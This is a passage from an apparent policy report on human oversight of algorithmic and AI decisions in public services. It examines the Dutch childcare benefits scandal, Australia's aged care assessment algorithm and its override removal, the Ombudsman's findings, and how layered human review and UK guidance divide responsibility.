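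Finally, people can't ask an organisation to explain how it used AI if they don't know that it did. Mrs Khan's daughter may conclude that the social worker lied about her mother, and complain only about the social worker. Telling Mrs Khan about the recording at the start of the meeting wouldn't prevent this, because her daughter wasn't there and reads the file months later. A line in the record could name the tool, the person who checked the draft and the person to contact about a correction.

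An experiment by Meers and colleagues suggests that such details matter to people. Each of 1,102 carers in England received one of three versions of a story about a needs assessment. In the first, the social worker typed the notes. In the other two, an AI tool summarised a recording, and the social worker either checked and corrected the summary or used it unchecked. The table shows the percentage of carers who agreed with each statement minus the percentage who disagreed.

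| Statement about the process | Typed notes | AI, checked | AI, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was transparent | 35.4 | 41.1 | −20.0 |
| It gave the social worker enough information for a fair decision | 38.6 | 42.9 | −14.2 |
| It respected the person's privacy | 52.5 | 15.3 | −2.8 |
| It gave the person enough control | 18.1 | 5.6 | −43.7 |

When someone checked the AI's output, carers rated the process about as transparent and fair as typed notes, but they were still much more concerned about privacy. A client therefore has reason to want to know both that staff used AI and whether anybody checked the result. The sample wasn't representative, and participants were responding to a hypothetical story that told them whether the check took place. A real client would know this only if somebody told her.

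### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax administration wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare allowance fraud or demanded far too much money back from them. Many fell deeply into debt. An algorithm was only part of the problem, though the scandal is often described as an algorithm's failure.

From 2013, the Dutch tax administration scored applications for risk with a model that learned from earlier cases, and officials examined the applications with the highest scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who reviewed high-scoring applications received no information about why the scores were high.

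The model affected which parents came under scrutiny, but the consequences they faced depended largely on an all-or-nothing reading of the law. Under this reading, parents who couldn't prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs lost the whole allowance. In an invented example, a mother receives €9,000 towards childcare costs of €10,000 but can prove payments of only €9,700. If her allowance were reduced in proportion, she would repay 3 per cent of it, or €270. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she would repay the full €9,000.

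| What happened to parents | Main source |
|---|---|
| Officials examined some of them partly because they weren't Dutch | The model, and the people who chose its indicators |
| They had to repay a year's allowance over a small shortfall | The law, as the tax administration and the courts read it |
| They lost payments because their childminding agency was under suspicion | Anti-fraud policy |
| They couldn't repay in affordable instalments after officials accused them of intent or gross negligence | Debt collection policy |
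| They couldn't find out what they had done wrong | Poor explanations and incomplete files |

A perfectly fair model would have spread these harms more evenly, and a more accurate one might have spared some parents an investigation, but neither would have changed the repayment rule. Human review couldn't do much about the rule either, because an official who correctly found a €300 shortfall was expected to recover the whole allowance.

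The scandal shows four of the five gaps. Front-line officials had to apply a rule they had no power to soften. In 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax administration, wrote in a memo that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice. The Dutch ombudsman criticised the treatment of the same group that year and recommended compensation, but he could not order it.

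Each institution could also say that another was responsible. The tax administration relied on court judgments that upheld the strict rule, and the judges relied on their reading of a law that parliament had passed. Parents did not know that a model had scored them. The gap involving providers did not arise here, because the tax administration ran the model itself and could not blame a supplier's contract for its lack of access to evidence.

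By the strict definition, the main gap was temporary. Ministers had the power to change the rule much earlier, but parents, lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament had to work for years to make them explain why they hadn't. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry criticised ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax administration. The government resigned the following month.

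Thompson is sceptical when leaders publicly take responsibility. He says they typically suffer few consequences, and that the search for others who were responsible often ends there. Mark Rutte, the prime minister who resigned, was leading a new government a year later. But the search continued in this case, and a second parliamentary inquiry reported in 2024.

The most important correction to the repayment rule came before the resignation. In October 2019, the Netherlands' highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing reading and allowed the tax administration to grant a reduced allowance in proportion to what a parent could prove. That decision would have been worth €8,730 to the mother in the example, regardless of her score from the model.

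## Australia's aged care assessment algorithm, followed through every layer

Since 1 November 2025, Australian aged care assessors have had to accept the level of home support that an algorithm calculates for an older person, even when they think it is plainly wrong. Dutch tax officials could soften the repayment rule once a court had reinterpreted the law, but the Australian assessors are still waiting for parliament to act.

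### How the tool sets a level of care

Support at Home, a government programme, subsidises care and services such as cleaning, meals and gardening for older Australians who want to stay in their homes. An assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire that includes 11 clinically validated tests. An algorithm then assigns the person one of eight funding levels, places them in a more basic programme, or classifies them as ineligible for ongoing home support. A second algorithm sets the priority of people who qualify for Support at Home.

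The algorithm works from what the assessor records, according to *Dot points on override* (Blackwood, 2025), an email that Australia's Department of Health, Disability and Ageing later released with related papers. Those papers describe a three-step calculation. It starts with what the person can do, such as washing or walking unaided, then takes account of how well existing help meets their needs, and finally adjusts for "compounding factors" that make a person's situation more complex. The government's rules set out the first two steps. The third uses regression equations, which are formulas fitted to past data.

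The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* calls this a "rules-based algorithm". It applies fixed rules and equations and doesn't learn from each new case, so it isn't machine learning in the usual sense. As with AI, though, somebody has to be able to recognise and change a result that is wrong for the person being assessed. A fixed formula should be easier to oversee, since anyone who has it can recalculate a result, but the public didn't have all of it for the first 11 months.

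Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* reports annual funding ranging from A$10,731 at level 1 to A$78,106 at level 8. A result one level too low costs a person about A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year, or roughly A$440 to A$1,670 for each month the mistake lasts.

According to the same article, designers would ideally set the levels by assessing a large number of people, finding out what care each needed, and checking whether that care produced good outcomes. There is no public evidence that anyone did this. Instead, experts estimated how much support a given set of answers implied, and experts can disagree.

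### Assessors who could see a wrong result

Assessors still use their judgement when they interview people, choose which tests to use and write the support plan. They can also recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care, whatever the algorithm produces. But they can't move someone from level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support. The department said in its prepared answers for assessment companies that there would be no exception for First Nations people.

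Suppose an assessor records by mistake that Mr Rossi can shower alone. The official who approves the decision has 42 days to request a correction. If every answer is accurate but the algorithm still assigns a level that is too low, there is nothing to correct, and the assessor has to accept that level.

Some assessors evidently did recognise results like this. In *Senate Speech*, Scarr read out a woman's account of an assessor who was "surprised and disappointed" by the outcome, as were her doctor and her husband's specialists. He also quoted Lynda Henderson, who helped develop the tool. She did not object to the questions, but called the scoring "absolutely ridiculously simplistic" and thought ending the override was the worst thing the government had done.

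The department blamed the assessors, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Monique Ryan, an independent MP, replied that the department had "missed the point". Inaccurate answers can produce a bad result, so the department will have been right about some cases. But its defence doesn't cover cases where the answers were accurate, and it puts assessors in the position that Elish compared to a crumple zone.

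The rule also gives a conscientious assessor a reason to misreport. If she can't change Mr Rossi's level, she can still describe his balance as a little worse than it is. He might get the right funding, but his record would be false, and the department would use that false data to refine its algorithm.

Professional regulators could do little about this. An assessor who accepted a wrong level was following the department's instructions, so a complaint about her to the nursing regulator would probably fail, and even a successful complaint would not change the algorithm.

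### What the assessment companies could check

The assessment delegate does most of a supervisor's work here, formally approving services and deciding the person's level. As Blackwood explained by email, the law requires delegates to follow the criteria and methods in the rules. The delegate therefore gives the assessment a second reading but has no more power over the level than the assessor.

A delegate can still check the answers, which entirely determine the result. She might notice that Mr Rossi's file mentions three falls while the form describes him as steady on his feet. How often anyone checks depends on the organisations that employ assessors. In December 2024 the department awarded them five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion, which included quality control requirements.

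The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had not made sure that the organisations met these requirements or verified that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* relays both findings from The Guardian. They badly weaken the department's defence, because if it believed that wrong results came from wrong answers, it had every reason to check the people entering those answers.

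The department also relaxed its demands for speed. 7.30's television report *More than 100,000 Australians on wait list to be assessed* (2025) describes a target of completing 90 per cent of urgent assessments within 10 days, which the department acknowledged it would temporarily not enforce. That was arguably sensible, because about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025 and rushed interviews produce poor answers, but leaving quality controls unenforced has no such benefit.

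From 1 November, the department would regularly monitor how often assessors used the override button and work with organisations whose overrides didn't follow the new guidance. It promised a "supportive and educational approach".

### What the department knew

The department built the algorithm on data from a three-month trial that began in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. It hired Taylor Fry, a consultancy, to review the data. Fewer than 3 per cent of participants took the depression test or either of the two incontinence tests, which is at most 660 people for each test. Taylor Fry thought the others probably hadn't met the criteria for taking them. Few people took the tests of memory and thinking in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded assessors how important these tests were.

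Taylor Fry limited its opinion mainly to whether the data were good enough to build a system that would run alongside funding decisions without determining them. It thought it prudent to run any such system for a while before funding depended on it. Its remit did not cover whether the algorithm would work well enough to replace a human decision-maker, and it urged the department to validate the data further.

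Taylor Fry also understood that the department would test the model substantially, and that the results would help decide how far a person kept the final say. The government seems to have decided sooner. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate hearing was told the government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, which was in May 2024. The department now says that more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 informed changes to the algorithm, but all of them took place after that decision.

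On the eve of the launch, officials telephoned the assessment organisations about the new limits. Their briefing included the question of how the department knew the algorithm would give the correct outcome if assessors could no longer exercise clinical judgement. The suggested answer began with the 22,000 assessments. A large sample helps in building an algorithm, but it can't show that the results are right unless somebody compares them with the care people turn out to need.

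### Consistent results and correct results

The department's main argument for removing discretion is that people with similar needs should get the same funding. This is a serious argument, because if one assessor often raises levels and another never does, Mr Rossi's care depends on who visits him. An assertive family may also get more from a sympathetic assessor than a man who lives alone would. The department also points out that funding is limited, so a generous decision for one person may mean a longer wait for someone else.

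But results can be consistent and wrong. In this invented example, 100 people all need level 5.

| Who sets the level | Given level 4 | Given level 5 | Given level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, with no override | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Assessors, using their own judgement | 15 | 70 | 15 |

In this example, the algorithm treats all 100 people alike but gives them all too little, while the assessors get 70 right despite treating people unequally. With different numbers the algorithm could easily do better, so the choice between them should depend on how often each is correct, which neither the trial data nor the Ombudsman's later inquiry measured.

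The algorithm's consistency also extends only to what the tool records. When the aged care minister, Sam Rae, defended its consistent rules, MND Australia replied on behalf of people with motor neurone disease, who live for an average of 27 months after diagnosis, in its *Response to Minister Rae’s comments on Aged Care assessment system* (2026). Two women might give identical answers in March, though one has stable arthritis and the other has motor neurone disease and will be unable to feed herself by winter. Unless the compounding factors allow for that, the algorithm will assign both women the same level, even though one will soon need much more care.

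Assessors still have some discretion, because they decide how to ask a question and how to record a hesitant reply. Two assessors could describe the same man differently, and the algorithm might then give him two different levels. Without the override, assessors can no longer correct the result openly, with a written reason, but differences in how they fill in the form remain.

The department could have kept the override and tracked how assessors used it, since the system already prompted them for a reason each time. If one organisation's staff raised levels far more often than others did, the department could have asked why. If assessors across the country kept raising the level for people with the same disease, the fault would probably have been in the algorithm. By forbidding these overrides, the department gave up what might have been its best evidence of pattern errors.

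### Complaints, reviews and parliament

An older person who disagrees with the level has 28 days from receiving the decision to ask the department to reconsider it. About 800 people had asked for a review by the time the Hindustan Times article appeared. Aged Care Guide, an Australian information site, gives the outcomes of 541 requests.

| Outcome | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 17% |
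| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 24% |
| Withdrawn | 215 | 40% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 19% |

Of the 224 requests that ended in a ruling on the decision itself, 59 per cent succeeded. That rate can't be applied to all levels, because people who are satisfied with theirs don't ask for a review, but it should still have worried the department. Reviewers were probably bound by the same rules as assessors, so many of the successes may have come from correcting answers, and people whose answers were accurate may have had less chance of success. The 215 withdrawals are hard to interpret, because some people may have obtained a new assessment and others may have given up or died.

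The Senate had begun an inquiry into Support at Home on 4 November 2025, three days after the launch. Its terms of reference, listed in Parliament of Australia's *Support at Home Program*, also cover fees, prices and the effects on hospitals, so the algorithm was one topic among several. At one hearing David Pocock, an independent senator, asked the department what assessors were for if they couldn't override the tool. According to Aged Care Guide, senators learned in separate questioning that nobody had trialled the algorithm before the rollout or consulted care providers and consumer advocates before removing the override. The 22,000 and 200,000 assessments the department cited don't necessarily contradict this, because they involved earlier versions.

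Pressure also came from the lower house. In February 2026 Ryan asked Rae whether the reforms were "robo aged care" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). Later that month, crossbench politicians wrote a letter, *Implementation of Aged Care Reforms* (2026), asking for an urgent update on problems that included the assessment system. In March the minister still insisted that complaints were minimal, according to Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool*.

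Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on aged care, then introduced a bill to restore the override. HelloCare (2026), an aged care news site, reported in June that the bill would let assessors change a result they judged inaccurate, require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and allow everyone assessed since November 2025 to seek a reassessment. The bill needed crossbench support to pass.

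### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, began investigating in April 2026. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported that his office was at first examining complaints about the assessment system and not the algorithm, a distinction critics found close to absurd. MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) warned that an inquiry confined to complaints could miss the central issue.

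In his 104-page report, published on 26 October, he went well beyond individual complaints and found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he confirmed that assessors had no legal authority to replace the tool's decisions, and found that public information didn't adequately explain how answers led to results. He also found that the department had given a misleading impression of its trials and consultations, which had covered earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

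Anderson was particularly critical of the department's grasp of the law. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes him as saying that the department did not, and perhaps still does not, understand "key components of the legal framework it created". The released papers are consistent with this criticism. In mid-October 2025, less than two weeks before the launch, officials were still emailing each other about what authority people had to depart from the algorithm.

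The department had also made too little use of complaints to detect faults, according to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026), a French summary of the report. One complaint came from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological illness who faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite her considerable needs. A wait that long would take up about two-fifths of the average survival time after a diagnosis of motor neurone disease.

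The inquiry examined the law, the contracts and the explanations surrounding the algorithm, although some critics had wanted it to examine the algorithm itself. It showed that the department had poor grounds for making the results binding. It did not test whether the results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong, so it did not show whether a typical result is too low.

Anderson made ten recommendations. The most important is to change the law so that delegates can substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. He also called for a full review of the assessment legislation and the rules behind the algorithm, an independent clinical evaluation, stronger audits and clearer explanations of how to seek a review.

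### Robodebt's unfinished recommendations

Robodebt was an Australian scheme that used automated calculations to demand repayment of welfare benefits between 2015 and 2019. It often spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits, and could receive a bill for money she didn't owe. In 2023, a Royal Commission into the scheme recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review and a plain-language explanation, and that agencies publish the business rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Anderson found that the department had complied with neither recommendation, although creating a national auditor seems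 a job for the whole government.

Officials had discussed publication before the launch. One wrote on 19 October 2025 that experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was "not a black box model", but noted that the rules left out the regression equations. Anderson called the tool a "technological black box". Both descriptions are fair, since the formula was simple enough to examine but outsiders didn't have it. The department published information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026, and Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use it to reproduce results. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* describes an earlier case in which Anderson found that computers had unlawfully cancelled benefits for 9,642 job seekers. The law in that case required officials to consider each person's circumstances, and the software bypassed that step. The legal problem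 in aged care is different because the law itself rules out such discretion, so obeying the law doesn't solve it.

### What has changed since

In July 2026 the government announced a procedure for assessors to refer doubtful results to the department. Anderson doubted this was enough. On 16 October, ten days before his report, the government announced a stronger review route for some decisions. It expects a route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has commissioned an independent review of how the system sets funding levels and priority, and that review should report in the first half of 2027.

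The department only "noted" the recommendation to restore the override, so it committed to nothing. Referral has some advantages over an override, because a central team can treat similar cases alike and count them. But the older person has to wait for an answer. Limiting referral to "exceptional circumstances" may also exclude somebody whose result is wrong in an ordinary way, even though a man who needs level 5 and gets level 4 loses the same money either way.

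A Senate committee went further in November. Its interim report made 19 recommendations, including immediately changing the law to allow human intervention at the point of assessment, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. Senators from several parties supported the change. Aged Care Guide had listed Ruston's bill as before the Senate while the Ombudsman was still investigating. The committee's request implies that parliament had not yet restored the override.

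| Layer | What it knew | What it could change | What it did, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors | The person's circumstances, and sometimes that the level was wrong | Answers and support plans, but not the level | Accepted the algorithm's results from November 2025 |
| Delegates and assessment organisations | The answers and results in many files | Errors in the answers, within 42 days | Approved the algorithm's levels from November 2025, under quality controls that the department did not enforce |
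| Department and ministers | The limits of the 2023 trial, the unpublished equations and the review outcomes | The rules, contracts and publication, and proposals for new law | Decided to end the override by May 2024; announced a referral procedure in July 2026; published information on the algorithm in October 2026; plan a new review route for January 2027 |
| Professional regulators | An assessor's conduct, if somebody complained | Her registration, but not the algorithm | Had no power to correct a level at any stage |
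| Commonwealth Ombudsman | Complaints, documents and the legal framework, but not the error rate | Nothing directly | Began investigating in April 2026; made ten recommendations in October |
| Parliament | Constituents' cases and evidence from hearings | The law | Began a Senate inquiry in November 2025; received an override bill by June 2026; a committee called for immediate change in November |

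## How to divide oversight between the layers

Australia's aged care algorithm had people at every layer of oversight, yet some older people received levels of support that their assessors thought were wrong. Organisations often respond to a failure by adding another check, but this can reduce errors only if the new checker can see something the others can't and the others stay as careful as they were.

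### What a second reader adds

The best-known argument for several layers is the Swiss cheese model of James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents. In *Human error* (2000), he compared an organisation's defences to slices of cheese, each with holes because every defence sometimes fails. An error that gets through one slice is usually stopped by the next, and it causes harm only when the holes in all the slices line up.

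Reason traced the holes to two sources. Active failures are mistakes by people in direct contact with the work, such as a social worker who skims a draft. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers and managers, and can go unnoticed for years. One latent condition can put a hole in the same place in several slices. If a council lets its provider delete recordings early, the supervisor, the auditor and the professional regulator all lose the same evidence.

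The layers therefore have to miss different errors. The invented council described earlier illustrates what happens when they miss the same ones. Its AI note-taker makes 30 consequential errors a month, and its social workers catch 21. Suppose the council hires a second reader to go through every assessment.

| What happens | Social workers catch | Second reader catches | Errors entering the record |
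|---|---|---|---|
| There is no second reader | 21 | – | 9 |
| The second reader catches half of what is left | 21 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| The last 9 can't be recognised without the recording, which she doesn't have | 21 | 0 | 9 |
| Social workers relax and catch 40 per cent instead of 70 | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Social workers relax and she has no recording | 12 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

In the last row, 18 errors reach the second reader. Nine of them can be detected only from the recording. Although she catches half of the others, the council would have had better results without her.

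The same sum gives the point at which carelessness cancels the benefit. If social workers catch a share p of the errors, and the second reader catches a share s of the rest, the number entering the record is:

30 × (1 − p) × (1 − s)

If the second reader catches half of the errors the first reader misses (s = 50 per cent), the second reading helps as long as the first reader still catches more than 40 per cent of all errors (p). A supervisor who reads 5 per cent of files and recognises a third of the errors in them has an s of only about 1.7 per cent. If her checks lowered the share of errors that social workers catch by even half a percentage point, they would miss about as many extra errors as she caught.

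If a council uses AI as its second reader, the AI won't get bored, but two passes by the same model tend to miss the same things. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, used eight setups of OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Human coders had already labelled the questions, and each setup disagreed with them about 30 per cent of the time. If those disagreements had been independent, all eight setups would have been expected to disagree with the coders on less than one question in the whole set (0.3⁸ × 1,200). In fact, on 191 questions all eight gave the same label as each other and a different one from the coders.

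Some of those questions were ambiguous, and the human coders may have been wrong about others. Yorke also tested only one model, so a second model from another company might have agreed with the first less often. But if a council checks its drafts twice with the same model and finds no disagreement, it has learned very little about whether the drafts are right.

### Whether people check less when others check too

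The drop from 70 to 40 per cent in the table is invented. Psychologists have studied the real effect, called social loafing, in which people put less effort into a shared task than they would alone.

In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), participants looked for defects on images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half received boards that a robot had already inspected and marked. The robot was fairly reliable but missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, while those working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups looked over almost all of each board and rated their own effort as high, so the second group seem to have looked without paying full attention. If a manager had asked them whether they had checked properly, they would have sincerely said yes.

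Adding a second person doesn't necessarily improve oversight. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues had people monitor a simulated flight with an automated aid, either alone or in crews of two. The crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that the aid failed to report, and as likely to follow its advice when other instruments contradicted it. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow contradicted advice, but it did not reduce the number of events they missed. A training course may therefore not help staff notice what an AI draft has left out.

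The council can roughly estimate the loss from the circuit-board experiment. People who worked after the robot caught about 21 per cent fewer of the defects it missed. If social workers slackened by the same proportion when they knew about the second reader, they would catch 55 per cent of errors instead of 70. About 13.5 errors would reach her and about 6.75 would enter the record. That is still fewer than the nine that would enter without her, but half the expected benefit would be lost. This is only an illustration, because circuit boards are very different from care records and the experiment put the other checker before the person rather than after.

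Other people can also make a checker more careful. In a separate experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants who had to account for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer automation bias errors. The difference may be that a social worker has a reason to relax if she thinks her supervisor will catch her mistakes, but a reason to check a draft if she expects to be asked how she checked it. The council could therefore have its second reader send each finding back to the social worker who signed the record, instead of correcting the record without telling them.

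### Which drafts reach the reviewer

At 15 minutes each, reading all 1,000 assessments would take a second reader 250 hours a month, which is more than one full-time job. The obvious way to save time is to review only the drafts the software rates as least certain, and British government guidance describes sending uncertain outputs to trained reviewers. Whoever writes the selection rule then decides which drafts the reviewer sees.

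Yorke tested a rule of this kind on the classified questions. The model attaches a probability to each piece of text it produces, and the rule sent an answer for review if the probability extracted for a topic code was below 0.99. Across the eight setups, the same rule flagged from 0.9 to 41.0 per cent of answers. The table compares the default setup with one in which the model reasoned step by step before answering. The last row is calculated from the others.

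| | Default setup | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged for review | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| All answers that matched the human coders | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| Unflagged answers that matched them | 83.6% | 68.7% |
| Mismatches that would have skipped review | about 35% | about 98% |

The two setups were almost equally accurate, so an organisation that compared only their accuracy would have had no reason to prefer either. But a reviewer would have received about two-thirds of the doubtful answers with one setup and almost none with the other, however well trained and conscientious she was.

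The most extreme figure should be treated with caution. When the model reasons first, the rule may pick up the probability of a topic code that appears before the final answer, so it may not be measuring confidence in the answer. The numbers also shouldn't be applied to a note-taker, because Yorke didn't observe any reviewers and sorting parliamentary questions is much simpler than drafting a care assessment. But the selection rule still needs to be tested as well as the reviewer. The council could run 50 drafts with known errors through the rule and count how many reach the reviewer.

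It would also need to be strict about what counts as passing a test. Yorke analysed 37 British and European documents on checking AI in public services, and found that they generally expect testing and human review but leave most measures and thresholds to the organisation or the provider. One British testing framework's example threshold is that reviewers judge more than 80 per cent of sampled outputs acceptable. The hypothetical note-taker produces 97 drafts in 100 without consequential errors, so it could easily pass and still put 108 such errors into people's records every year.

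### Green's case against relying on the overseer

Ben Green's proposal that agencies justify algorithms publicly, mentioned earlier, rests on a broader argument against policies that require human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 documents, including laws and bills, official guidance, and material on American risk assessment tools such as Allegheny County's. Twenty of them, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. His argument is roughly as follows.

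1. These policies let governments use an algorithm in important decisions provided that a person oversees its results.
2. That protects the public only if people can do the overseeing.
3. The great majority of the research suggests that they can't do it reliably.
4. The policies therefore give little protection. They also make faulty algorithms look acceptable, and let agencies and vendors pass the blame to junior staff.
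5. Governments should stop treating the individual overseer as the main safeguard and should instead oversee the institution's decision to use the algorithm.

Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result. His argument is therefore aimed mostly at the practitioner and anyone who has to approve the case. His definition does not cover an auditor who compares 200 records with their recordings.

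The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which is too broad. Allegheny's call workers corrected many false scores, and the child protection teams in Grimon and Mills's trial seem to have done better with a score than the score would have done alone. But the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment passed on the AI's bias against women even though they overruled the AI nearly half the time. A fairer premise would be that people catch some kinds of error fairly often and other kinds hardly ever. That is enough to reject a policy that relies on a social worker to prevent bias, but it isn't a reason to stop her checking for invented sentences. Green doesn't suggest abandoning human oversight altogether.

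Later evidence supports the fourth premise. Australia's health department blamed assessors for results that the assessors had no power to change. Many of the employers the ICO spoke to had described their tools as decision support, although the tools probably made decisions alone.

His alternative has two stages. An agency first writes a justification for using the algorithm in a high-stakes decision. The justification has to show that the algorithm suits the task, and give evidence that any proposed human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency shouldn't use it, however many people oversee it. In the second stage, the agency publishes the justification, and the public must review and approve it through a democratic process before the agency may use the algorithm.

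One objection is that institutions fail too, and their failures reach more people. A careless social worker harms a few clients, while the Dutch tax administration harmed tens of thousands of families. Green would give the job of justifying an algorithm to institutions just like the Australian department that wrote the aged care rules.

Green's second stage partly answers this, because the institution can't approve its own justification. Outsiders would have asked the Australian department for trials of the version it meant to use, and it would have had to run them or admit that it hadn't. But the law that denies Australia's assessors an override had already gone through parliament, which is a form of democratic approval. The Commonwealth Ombudsman later found that the department had given a misleading impression of its trials. Public approval therefore protects people only if someone independent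 can test the evidence before the vote.

A council could also claim that a note-taker falls outside a rule about high-stakes decisions because it doesn't decide anything. Yorke argues that such tools should be examined anyway, because what AI includes and how it groups material shape what decision-makers know. But if 85 councils each held their own public approval of the same note-taker, they would waste a lot of effort. One published test of the tool, followed by a local decision about how to use it, would take less work and probably be better.

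### Laux's institutionalised distrust

Oxford researcher Johann Laux starts from much the same evidence but keeps the human overseer. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he accepts that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, and draws on how democracies deal with the same problem in politicians. Because voters don't assume that ministers are honest, democracies hold elections, divide powers between institutions and let courts review decisions, so that the system can survive a bad minister.

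Laux draws six principles from this tradition. Overseers should have to justify their decisions, hold their mandates for a limited period, and make important decisions collectively. No single institution should have too much power. Courts or other bodies should be able to review what overseers do, and the process should be transparent.

He also separates two roles. In the first, there is no decision until a person makes one, as when a social worker signs an assessment, but the person can easily end up signing without really deciding. In the second, the system has already produced a result and the person's job is to correct it. This role is easy to neglect because the result stands if the overseer does nothing.

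For the invented council, distrust might mean that approval of the note-taker lapses after a year unless elected members renew it. The compliance officer who counts errors could report to someone other than the director who promised the savings. Two people could choose the audit sample. These measures cost little and don't assume that anybody is dishonest.

Laux's proposal differs from Green's mainly in timing. Green puts the hardest question before the agency may use the algorithm at all, while Laux's principles apply mostly to the people who oversee it afterwards. A council needs both, because the provider may change the model after approval and because supervision cannot fix a tool that was wrong for the job. Neither proposal has much of a track record in service organisations, so the case for them still rests on how other institutions work.

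### What the English and Scottish guidance asks of each layer

Britain has only just begun to turn such principles into instructions. Scotland issued interim guidance in August 2026, and England published guidance in November.

McLaughlin, Dickie and Wallace (2026) wrote *Interim Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence* as a letter to the heads of Scottish councils, health boards and the partnerships that run health and social care together. They encourage every organisation to have an AI oversight group with members from several disciplines. The group needn't be new, but people in the organisation must know who is responsible and where the expertise is. They also ask organisations to document risks and controls, reassess risk as systems and evidence change, and plan for each tool's whole life, including its retirement. Organisations should also think through contractual liability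 with suppliers and involve trade unions early.

The Scottish Social Services Council, Scotland's care workforce regulator, had already published a one-page guide for front-line workers, *Five key principles for the responsible use of AI* (2026), adapted from a Welsh guide. Under its principles, workers should check AI recommendations before acting on them and never use AI as their only source of information when supporting people. They answer for their own actions and decisions, and should report problems or inaccuracies to their manager "straight away".

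The Department for Education published the English guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), jointly with the Department of Health and Social Care. The guidance covers children's and adults' services and has a separate quick guide for practitioners. *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), the Department of Health and Social Care's announcement, describes principles on governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight. In it, Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker for children, says that organisations "must take responsibility for governing, implementing and supporting" the use of AI.

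A third English document, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026), is written for companies and charities that provide adult care. The department says that a member of care staff must review any care plan written with AI for accuracy, and that there is limited evidence that AI can write truly personalised plans.

| | England | Scotland |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioners | Keep professional judgement central; care staff review AI-written care plans | Check outputs, be open about using AI, answer for decisions, report problems |
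| Managers | Use the guidance as a single reference point for adopting AI | Receive workers' reports; make sure staff know who is responsible |
| Organisations | Govern, implement and support the use of AI | Have an oversight group, document risks, settle liability with suppliers |
| Government | Add further resources later | Publish a full framework; provide national training |
| Legal force | Non-statutory | An interim letter that encourages; existing legal and professional duties still apply |

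Neither document creates a new legal duty. A council that ignored the English guidance would not break the law just by doing so, although an inspector or an ombudsman could reasonably ask why it had. The "must" in the advice to care providers has the same limited force, except where it repeats an existing legal requirement, such as the duty to keep personal data accurate.

Scotland's two documents fit together unusually well. A worker raises concerns with her manager, and a group within the organisation identifies risks. A council still has to connect the manager to the group, because the group learns nothing if the manager deals with a report herself and doesn't pass it on. The letter also mentions a draft policy for Scottish councils that is a modest version of what Green wants. Under it, data ethics boards, with citizens among their members where possible, would approve and monitor AI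 projects.

The two governments also differ in tone about savings. The Scottish letter's signatories don't see AI, on its own, as a way to reduce headcount. English ministers announced their guidance with figures from a pilot in Swindon, where the time taken to write up an assessment fell from 4 hours to 1.5, and the time taken for the conversation from 1.5 hours to half an hour.

The second figure deserves more attention than it got. Some of the lost hour may have been pauses for typing. But a social worker's best way to recognise a false draft is to compare it with what she heard in that conversation, and if she really spends an hour less with the person, she will have less to check it against.

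### Matching errors to layers

Oversight works best when each layer looks for the errors it can see and passes on those it can't correct. The table shows one way to divide this work for five common kinds of error.

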